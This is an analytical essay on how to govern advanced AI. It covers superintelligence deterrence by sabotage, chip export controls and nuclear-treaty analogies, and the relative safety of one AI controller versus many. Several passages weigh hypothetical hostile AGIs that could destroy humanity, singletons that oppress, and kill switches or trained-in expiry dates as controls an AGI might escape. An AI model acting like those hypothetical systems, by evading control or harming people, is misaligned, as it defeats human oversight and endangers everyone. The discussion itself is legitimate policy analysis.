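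AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that states would struggle to see how far their rivals had got, which could lead them to miss a threat or attack needlessly. Suppose one suspicious project in 50 is a real bid for dominance, and intelligence agencies recognise 90 per cent of real bids but also raise a false alarm over 10 per cent of harmless projects. Only about 16 per cent of their alarms would then be correct, so a government that acted on every alarm would mostly sabotage harmless projects.

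*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that laboratories would also have to be secure enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, but not so secure that rival states couldn't watch and sabotage them. But laboratories could become so resistant to hacking and other covert methods that rivals could stop them only with missile strikes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls this situation dangerously unstable. A government might then have to choose between bombing a nuclear-armed rival and letting it win the AI race.

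Nuclear deterrence is simpler than MAIM in some respects. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the threatened retaliation comes only after it. Under MAIM, a state must act first, on uncertain evidence. It may have to do so repeatedly, because sabotage leaves a laboratory's knowledge intact and the laboratory can start over. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium.

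Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that the arrangement would need care, and suggest that states build data centres far from cities, let outsiders see some of what happens inside them, and tell one another in advance how they would escalate. These steps would make misunderstandings and civilian deaths less likely, but letting rivals look inside data centres requires much of the same verification as a treaty.

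AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* answers critics at RAND, including Iskander Rehman, who call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". It replies that a bid for total dominance is also unilateral and coercive, so sabotage can be proportionate self-defence. The article concedes that few governments yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but predicts that attitudes will change as the danger becomes clearer, as they did with nuclear weapons.

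Both replies argue fairly persuasively that the threat is legitimate. They do less to show that it would work, since a state cannot stop a project it has not noticed, even if it is entitled to. MAIM is most credible against a huge training run in a known location and least credible against a breakthrough that needs few chips, so falling computing requirements would weaken both MAIM and the cap.

### What export controls and nuclear treaties achieved

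Since 2022 the United States has tried to limit China's AI by restricting sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Export controls don't require the target's consent, and they have probably helped keep China's share of the world's AI computing small. Chinese firms have still stayed within months of the American leaders, sometimes without American chips.

Smuggling is one problem with US export controls on AI chips. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China. American policy has also been inconsistent. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December Washington still allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip case by case, while Congress was preparing to ban sales of the newer Blackwell generation for at least 18 months.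 The controls have slowed China, but they also give it a strong reason to develop its own chips, which would be harder for foreign inspectors to track.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has a better record. It took effect in 1970, has 191 parties, and offered countries peaceful nuclear technology in return for giving up the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The treaty is only part of the reason, since alliances and the cost of a bomb also discouraged many governments. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal and then tested a bomb. States still dispute whether that withdrawal was valid.

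Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. They learned the programme's full extent only after Iraq lost the war, and the inspection agency later sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites. An AI treaty that monitored only declared data centres could miss undeclared ones in the same way.

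How much access governments will accept is a separate problem. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed on a complete nuclear test ban only over the number of on-site inspections a year. The United States wanted seven, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. That summer they settled for a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could monitor from outside the other's territory, and continued to test underground. AI negotiators might similarly agree first on limits on the largest data centres, which satellites can already find.

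AI chips are in one way easier to control than uranium, because so few companies can make the best ones. But they are ordinary commercial goods that people own by the million, they emit no radiation, and thieves can copy the models trained on them. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability also falls by two thirds every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen this way. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their weapons, which many other states still resent. Countries without leading AI companies may be similarly reluctant to accept a cap that the United States and China supervise and could agree to loosen for themselves.

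## Whether one controller would be safer than many

Under a treaty, each state can still break the rules if it accepts the consequences. A single authority that could overrule every state would remove that option and end the race between developers. But nobody could stop the authority if it had bad aims or lost control of its own AI.

### The 10 per cent thought experiment

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who modelled conflict between AGIs, also ask whether people would be better off if one AGI defeated all the others or if a large population of AGIs survived. They imagine that each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AGI wins, people have a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If a large population survives, about a tenth of the AGIs will be on humanity's side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the large population. They add that even if most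 AGIs were unfriendly, people might keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do in international politics.

People's chance of survival in a world with many AGIs depends on how many friendly ones they need. If ten AGIs each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being friendly, the chance that at least one is friendly is 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If people need at least two friendly AGIs to survive, their chance falls to 26 per cent. If they need at least three, it falls to 7 per cent, which is worse than the 10 per cent chance they would have with a single AGI.

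A larger population makes the result more predictable. Among 100 independent AGIs, the chance of at least five friends is 98 per cent, but the chance of at least 20 is only 0.2 per cent. A large population is therefore very safe if people need well under a tenth of the AGIs on their side, but almost certainly fatal if they need well over a tenth.

The AGIs' chances of being friendly may not be independent, because developers use similar training methods and much of the same text. If all ten succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one is friendly stays at 10 per cent. If their outcomes are equally likely to be all the same or fully independent, that chance is about 38 per cent. Adding systems therefore helps only to the extent that their developers make different mistakes.

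The table compares two extreme cases. In the first, one friendly AGI is enough to save everyone. In the second, one hostile AGI is enough to destroy everyone, but each AGI has only a 10 per cent chance of being hostile.

| Chance that people survive | One AGI | Ten independent AGIs | Ten that share one fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has a 10% chance of being friendly, and one friend is enough | 10% | 65% | 10% |
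| Each has a 10% chance of being hostile, and one enemy is enough to destroy everyone | 90% | 35% | 90% |

In the second case, all ten AGIs would have to be friendly. If each had the original 10 per cent chance of being friendly, the probability of that would be one in ten billion.

Whether one controller would be safer than many depends on whether a single defender or a single attacker can decide the outcome, and this differs between fields. A single friendly AGI can protect many computers by finding and repairing software flaws, but a single hostile AGI with a laboratory might start a pandemic before anyone else could respond.

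How often people have to take the risk also matters. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a long conflict among many AGIs might kill bystanders, and that a single gamble on one AGI might then be safer. If a world of many AGIs had a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, its chance of avoiding one would fall below 90 per cent after little more than five years, but would take about 114 years to fall to 10 per cent. Someone who expects alignment to succeed therefore has much more reason to want a single AGI than someone who expects it to fail.

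*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* points out that a lone dominant AI would have to be perfectly aligned on the first attempt. With several systems, people could learn from one failure and correct the others, provided the failure left people able to do so.

### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

A well-known argument for stronger global authority concerns cases where a single attacker could cause a catastrophe. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

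He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. He thinks humanity was just lucky that physics made such weapons hard to build.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People and states also have very varied motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the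 death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small groups can cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear bombs | Extremely effective policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful states gain from a hugely destructive act | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | Global governance |
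| 2b | Many people each do a little damage | Much worse global warming | Global governance |
| 0 | A technology that seems safe causes a disaster by accident | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution before the first use |

AI could create more than one of Bostrom's types of vulnerability. A model that taught small groups to make a deadly pathogen would be a type 1 vulnerability. Bostrom mentions that a race to superintelligence could be type 2a, if the leading developer had to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone who takes greater risks.

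The argument for intensive policing concerns type 1 and has five premises:

1. Technology will one day let small groups cause mass destruction with materials they can easily get.
2. Among billions of people, some will want to do it.
3. Threats won't deter all of them, and governments can't keep the knowledge secret for long.
4. No adequate defence will be ready in time.
5. Police could still stop them by watching everyone closely enough to intercept nearly every attempt.

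If these premises hold, every country needs such a police force, because an attacker could work from any country without one. Some governments would refuse, so the world would also need an authority able to compel them.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be at least 8,000 people worldwide. If all of them tried to attack, police who stopped 99.9 per cent would still miss about eight. Civilisation could survive the loss of eight cities, but perhaps not eight releases of a pathogen that could each kill billions.

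He illustrates what such policing might involve with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI examines the recordings as they arrive, and officers investigate anything suspicious. At about $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He suggests that governments might build a system like this in advance and leave most of it switched off, because a dangerous discovery could give them only days or hours to react. He acknowledges that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could turn it on for its own purposes.

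### Objections about tyranny and error

*On the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that continued technological development may not be inevitable. The first point is true, but in the worst cases one person is enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is more promising for AI than for technology in general, because the largest AI projects need computing clusters that governments can find. Bostrom himself supports slowing particularly dangerous research while speeding up protective technology.

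The fourth premise also looks doubtful for some dangers. Masks and air filters, for instance, protect people from unknown pathogens without anyone monitoring citizens. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability can end when protection becomes affordable, but nobody knows whether that will happen for every dangerous technology.

Another objection, which *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* makes, is that giving power to a global government would probably increase existential risk overall. Bostrom agrees that such a government would be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, the new rulers might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better system.

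Bostrom's definition of devastation strengthens this objection, because humanity could eventually recover from a disaster that killed 15 per cent of its population but might never recover from a world government with complete surveillance and loyal AI soldiers. A small chance of permanent tyranny could therefore outweigh a larger chance of such devastation, though not an equal chance of extinction.

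Surveillance would also lead to false accusations. Bostrom suggests that after terrorists had destroyed a few cities, the public might support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If there were 8,000 plotters among eight billion people and the system caught all of them, that ratio would allow it to imprison 800,000 innocent people, or one in 10,000. An error rate of one in 1,000 would put eight million innocent people in prison.

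Repression might create more attackers. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković names this possibility after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat Ye Wenjie's father to death, and she later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković warns of a vicious circle in which surveillance radicalises people and the state responds with more surveillance. A novel isn't evidence of how often this happens. Bostrom also estimates that even halving the number of potential attackers would reduce the type 1 risk by only about 5 to 10 per cent, so a modest increase in attackers might matter little compared with the attacks that surveillance prevented.

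Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers can see which lines of work lead to danger and avoid them. Such a map would give governments time to prepare defences. It might also show a would-be attacker where to look, so somebody would have to decide who could read it.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He concludes that it provides one reason in favour of global policing, which people must weigh against other considerations that he doesn't assess, and he doesn't judge whether such policing would be desirable overall. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as tighter control of laboratory equipment and DNA synthesis.

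### A coalition of democracies

The world might get a single authority without anyone planning it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first AGI project could become a world government in practice. Its board would decide what the AGI valued. The AGI would soon be powerful enough to disarm other countries and stop rival projects, and nobody could force the project to share that power.

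Forethought recommends preparing for this possibility by putting the project under a coalition of democratic governments. A company's board has no experience of governing a society, and its chief executive might ignore or outwit it. A single government could become an autocracy, but if one member of a coalition did, the others could resist. Forethought doubts that the United States would agree to a fully global democracy. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project.

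Each member country would have a fixed number of votes, and larger countries would have more. If votes changed with population, a country could seize power by rapidly increasing its population, for example by creating millions of digital citizens. If every country had one vote, around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. But Forethought concedes that fixed votes could become very unfair as populations changed.

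The arrangement would be temporary, because people would design a better world government after more thought and with help from AGI. Forethought takes this idea from Intelsat, an international satellite consortium that began under interim rules.

In this proposal the member governments control the project, and their voters control the governments. This works only if the AGI follows the coalition's decisions rather than those of the member hosting the computers, since a host that took over the machines could ignore every vote. The arrangement is also meant to be temporary, but if the coalition became a world government, no outside power could make it renegotiate. Members would need to build the expiry date into the AGI, for instance by training it to stop obeying the board when the term ended, and to check that nobody had changed this training.

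Countries outside the coalition would have good reason to fear it. Forethought warns that they might steal the model or attack the project, and proposes offering them large benefits and credible assurances that the coalition will respect their sovereignty. The benefits are fairly easy to deliver, but the assurances are hard to make credible because a coalition able to overrule the whole world could break its promises. Outsiders would need a lasting way to enforce those promises before the coalition became that strong.

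Forethought holds these recommendations only weakly. It asks what would be desirable if the first project became a world government, without claiming that such a project would be desirable overall.

### Shared ownership

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes sharing ownership instead of sharing votes among governments. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The host government, probably the United States, would set safety rules and promise not to seize the companies. Rival countries that owned part of the project would have less reason to race against or sabotage it. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several, but if the plan used only one, governments could help it by holding back its competitors.

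Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). The coefficient would be about 0.96 for a project that all Americans owned equally and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for one that people owned in proportion to their current shareholdings. Ownership would be extremely unequal in both cases. Most countries also could not afford a large stake. Bostrom mentions a possible limit of 20 per cent for any one country, and a stake of that size in a company worth $1.4 trillion would cost $280 billion.

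Shareholders' control can also be out of proportion to the number of shares they own. Bostrom suggests several classes of share, with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. If a company had a billion ordinary shares with one vote each and a million founders' shares with 1,000 votes each, the founders would own about 0.1 per cent of the shares and have half the votes.

The company's directors would answer to its shareholders and to the host government. If the government broke its promise and tried to seize the company, investors could go to court. Bostrom also suggests placing some data centres abroad and giving foreign governments a kill switch that works only when enough of them use it. For example, nine countries could each hold a secret key and regularly send a signed message to the company's American data centres, which would keep running as long as at least four messages arrived. No single country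 could then stop the project, but any six could stop it by withholding their messages.

A kill switch like this could give outsiders the enforceable assurance that Forethought's coalition lacks. But the host government controls the buildings and might replace the hardware or copy the model to machines without the switch. The switch would also do little against a chief executive whose AI obeyed only him, once that AI could build its own data centres.

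*Open global investment comparisons and critique* also lists the objections that China limits foreign investment and that even the United States may be unable to credibly promise not to seize an AGI company. Bostrom replies that these objections concern whether governments could put the model into practice, not whether it is desirable, and that strong demand for American bonds shows that investors still trust the country. But a government has far more to gain from seizing an AI that could dominate the world than from defaulting on its debt.

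Wei Dai, another critic, objects that the model would reward company leaders and early investors for increasing existential risk. Bostrom prefers moral criticism to financial punishment for people who followed the incentives of the time, though he would accept higher taxes on their gains.

The proposal is close to how things already work. In the introduction to a later version, Bostrom calls it "basically the status quo" and says he doesn't hold it with very high conviction. Primack reported in October that Anthropic had applied to sell its shares to the public, partly because AI companies' revenue isn't keeping up with their spending (*Anthropic files for its IPO*, 2026). But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that the government is still far from promising to respect the company's independence.

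Bostrom intends the model for the period before full superintelligence, when property law and shareholder votes may still restrain a company. He expects people will need to rethink governance after that, and hopes AI advisers will help.

### A joint American and Chinese monopoly

The United States and China could also share a monopoly. Each government would take over its country's leading laboratories, and together they would stop everyone else from building comparable systems. The case for this starts from the same fear as the Vulnerable World Hypothesis, that advanced AI could make possible a cheap weapon against which there is no defence. Mutual deterrence might then work between two powers but not among a thousand. Acting early would also be less intrusive than waiting, because inspectors would have to watch more people as training became cheaper. The two governments could remove AI's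 dangerous abilities and still let the public use it for medicine or engineering.

The US and Chinese governments could each restrain the other, but nobody could restrain both. To the more than six billion people who live in other countries, the two governments would look like a single power.

This arrangement could fail if the partners fell out, because they would be the two most heavily armed opponents in history. It could also fail if they got along too well, because they could help each other suppress opposition at home, and a few leaders could keep power for as long as their AI obeyed them.

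Supporters can reply that most people might still live well. If AI made the world economy 100 times larger, rulers who gave away 1 per cent of it would give away as much as the whole world produces today. Only some of them would need to be generous, and those who were could threaten to retaliate against any colleague who tried to take the money back. This makes mass poverty less likely, but people who depend on a ruler's generosity cannot compel it, and they may want political freedom as well as comfort.

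A full monopoly is also a long way off. The two governments have agreed to little more than talks and unspecified "joint guardrails". To keep the technology to themselves, they would have to trust each other's inspectors, stop or absorb every other capable developer, and deal with the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

### Different values among the powerful

A benevolent ruler might still have mistaken values. This is a reason to spread power among people who disagree, even if one ruler could keep better order. A lone ruler may be surrounded by people and AI systems that flatter him, whereas rulers with different beliefs can challenge one another and notice what the others miss.

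Many controllers can also trade with one another. Suppose each of 1,000 powerful people values spending on their own favourite project 100 times as much as equal spending on a common cause, such as protecting wildlife. Acting alone, none of them would fund the common cause. But if all agree to contribute one unit, each gives up one unit of value and receives ten (1,000 × 0.01). With only 50 people, each would receive half a unit, so they would have no reason to agree.

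A more varied group of controllers is more likely to include someone dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 10,000 would champion an important cause that everyone else neglects, and that one in a million would destroy everything.

| People with power | At least one champion | No destroyer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | Almost 100% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 99.9% | 10% |
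| 10,000 | 63% | 99% | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99% | 95% | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 37% | 37% |

With these numbers, power does the most good when tens of thousands of people share it. Different assumptions would greatly change the best group size, but very small groups do badly unless many people support neglected causes. Small groups may also be less varied than their size suggests, because people who seize power together tend to have similar backgrounds and beliefs.

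Forethought uses a related argument to defend a coalition that leaves out most countries. Going from one ruler to a coalition of 100 million citizens increases the number of people represented 100-million-fold, while including the rest of the world increases it less than 100-fold. This is reasonable if the excluded people have much the same range of values as those inside, but less convincing if whole religions or political traditions are missing.

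In the table, every powerful person can act alone, as they could if each owned an advanced AI. If they had to vote, a single destroyer could do nothing, although a lone champion would also have to persuade others. Variety of values therefore doesn't require many controllers. One democratic coalition could represent hundreds of millions of people who disagree, while eight rival dictators might want much the same thing.

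### Whether one controller could last

Some critics think no single controller could remain in charge. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues that minds and governments stay united mainly when they face an outside opponent. A single controller would have none, so its parts would compete, as army branches and government agencies already do. Its values would also become outdated as it changed the world. The essay adds that mathematical results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems suggest no reasoning system can fully predict its own behaviour, so a single controller could never guarantee that its values would stay the same.

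The history of empires gives some support to the argument about factions, but those empires depended on people who could rebel. A singleton made of identical AI copies might be more united. The mathematical argument is weaker, because Gödel's theorems limit what certain formal systems can prove, and a government can stay in power for centuries without proving anything about itself.

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* gives three reasons to expect several powers rather than a singleton: extra intelligence may bring diminishing advantages, hardware takes time to build, and the leading developers are nearly level. A sudden breakthrough could still put one of them far ahead.

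The Palladium essay goes further and treats endless competition as good, because it is part of the process that created human beings and everything they value. But evolution also produced parasites and plagues, so creating something valuable doesn't show that a process should continue unchecked. The essay also accepts that the future it describes may be incompatible with natural humanity.

If singletons do break down, neither a world government that keeps the peace nor a tyranny could last forever. That is limited reassurance about tyranny, because a hostile singleton that held together for only a year might have time to kill everyone, and one that lasted a century could oppress several generations before its factions turned on each other.
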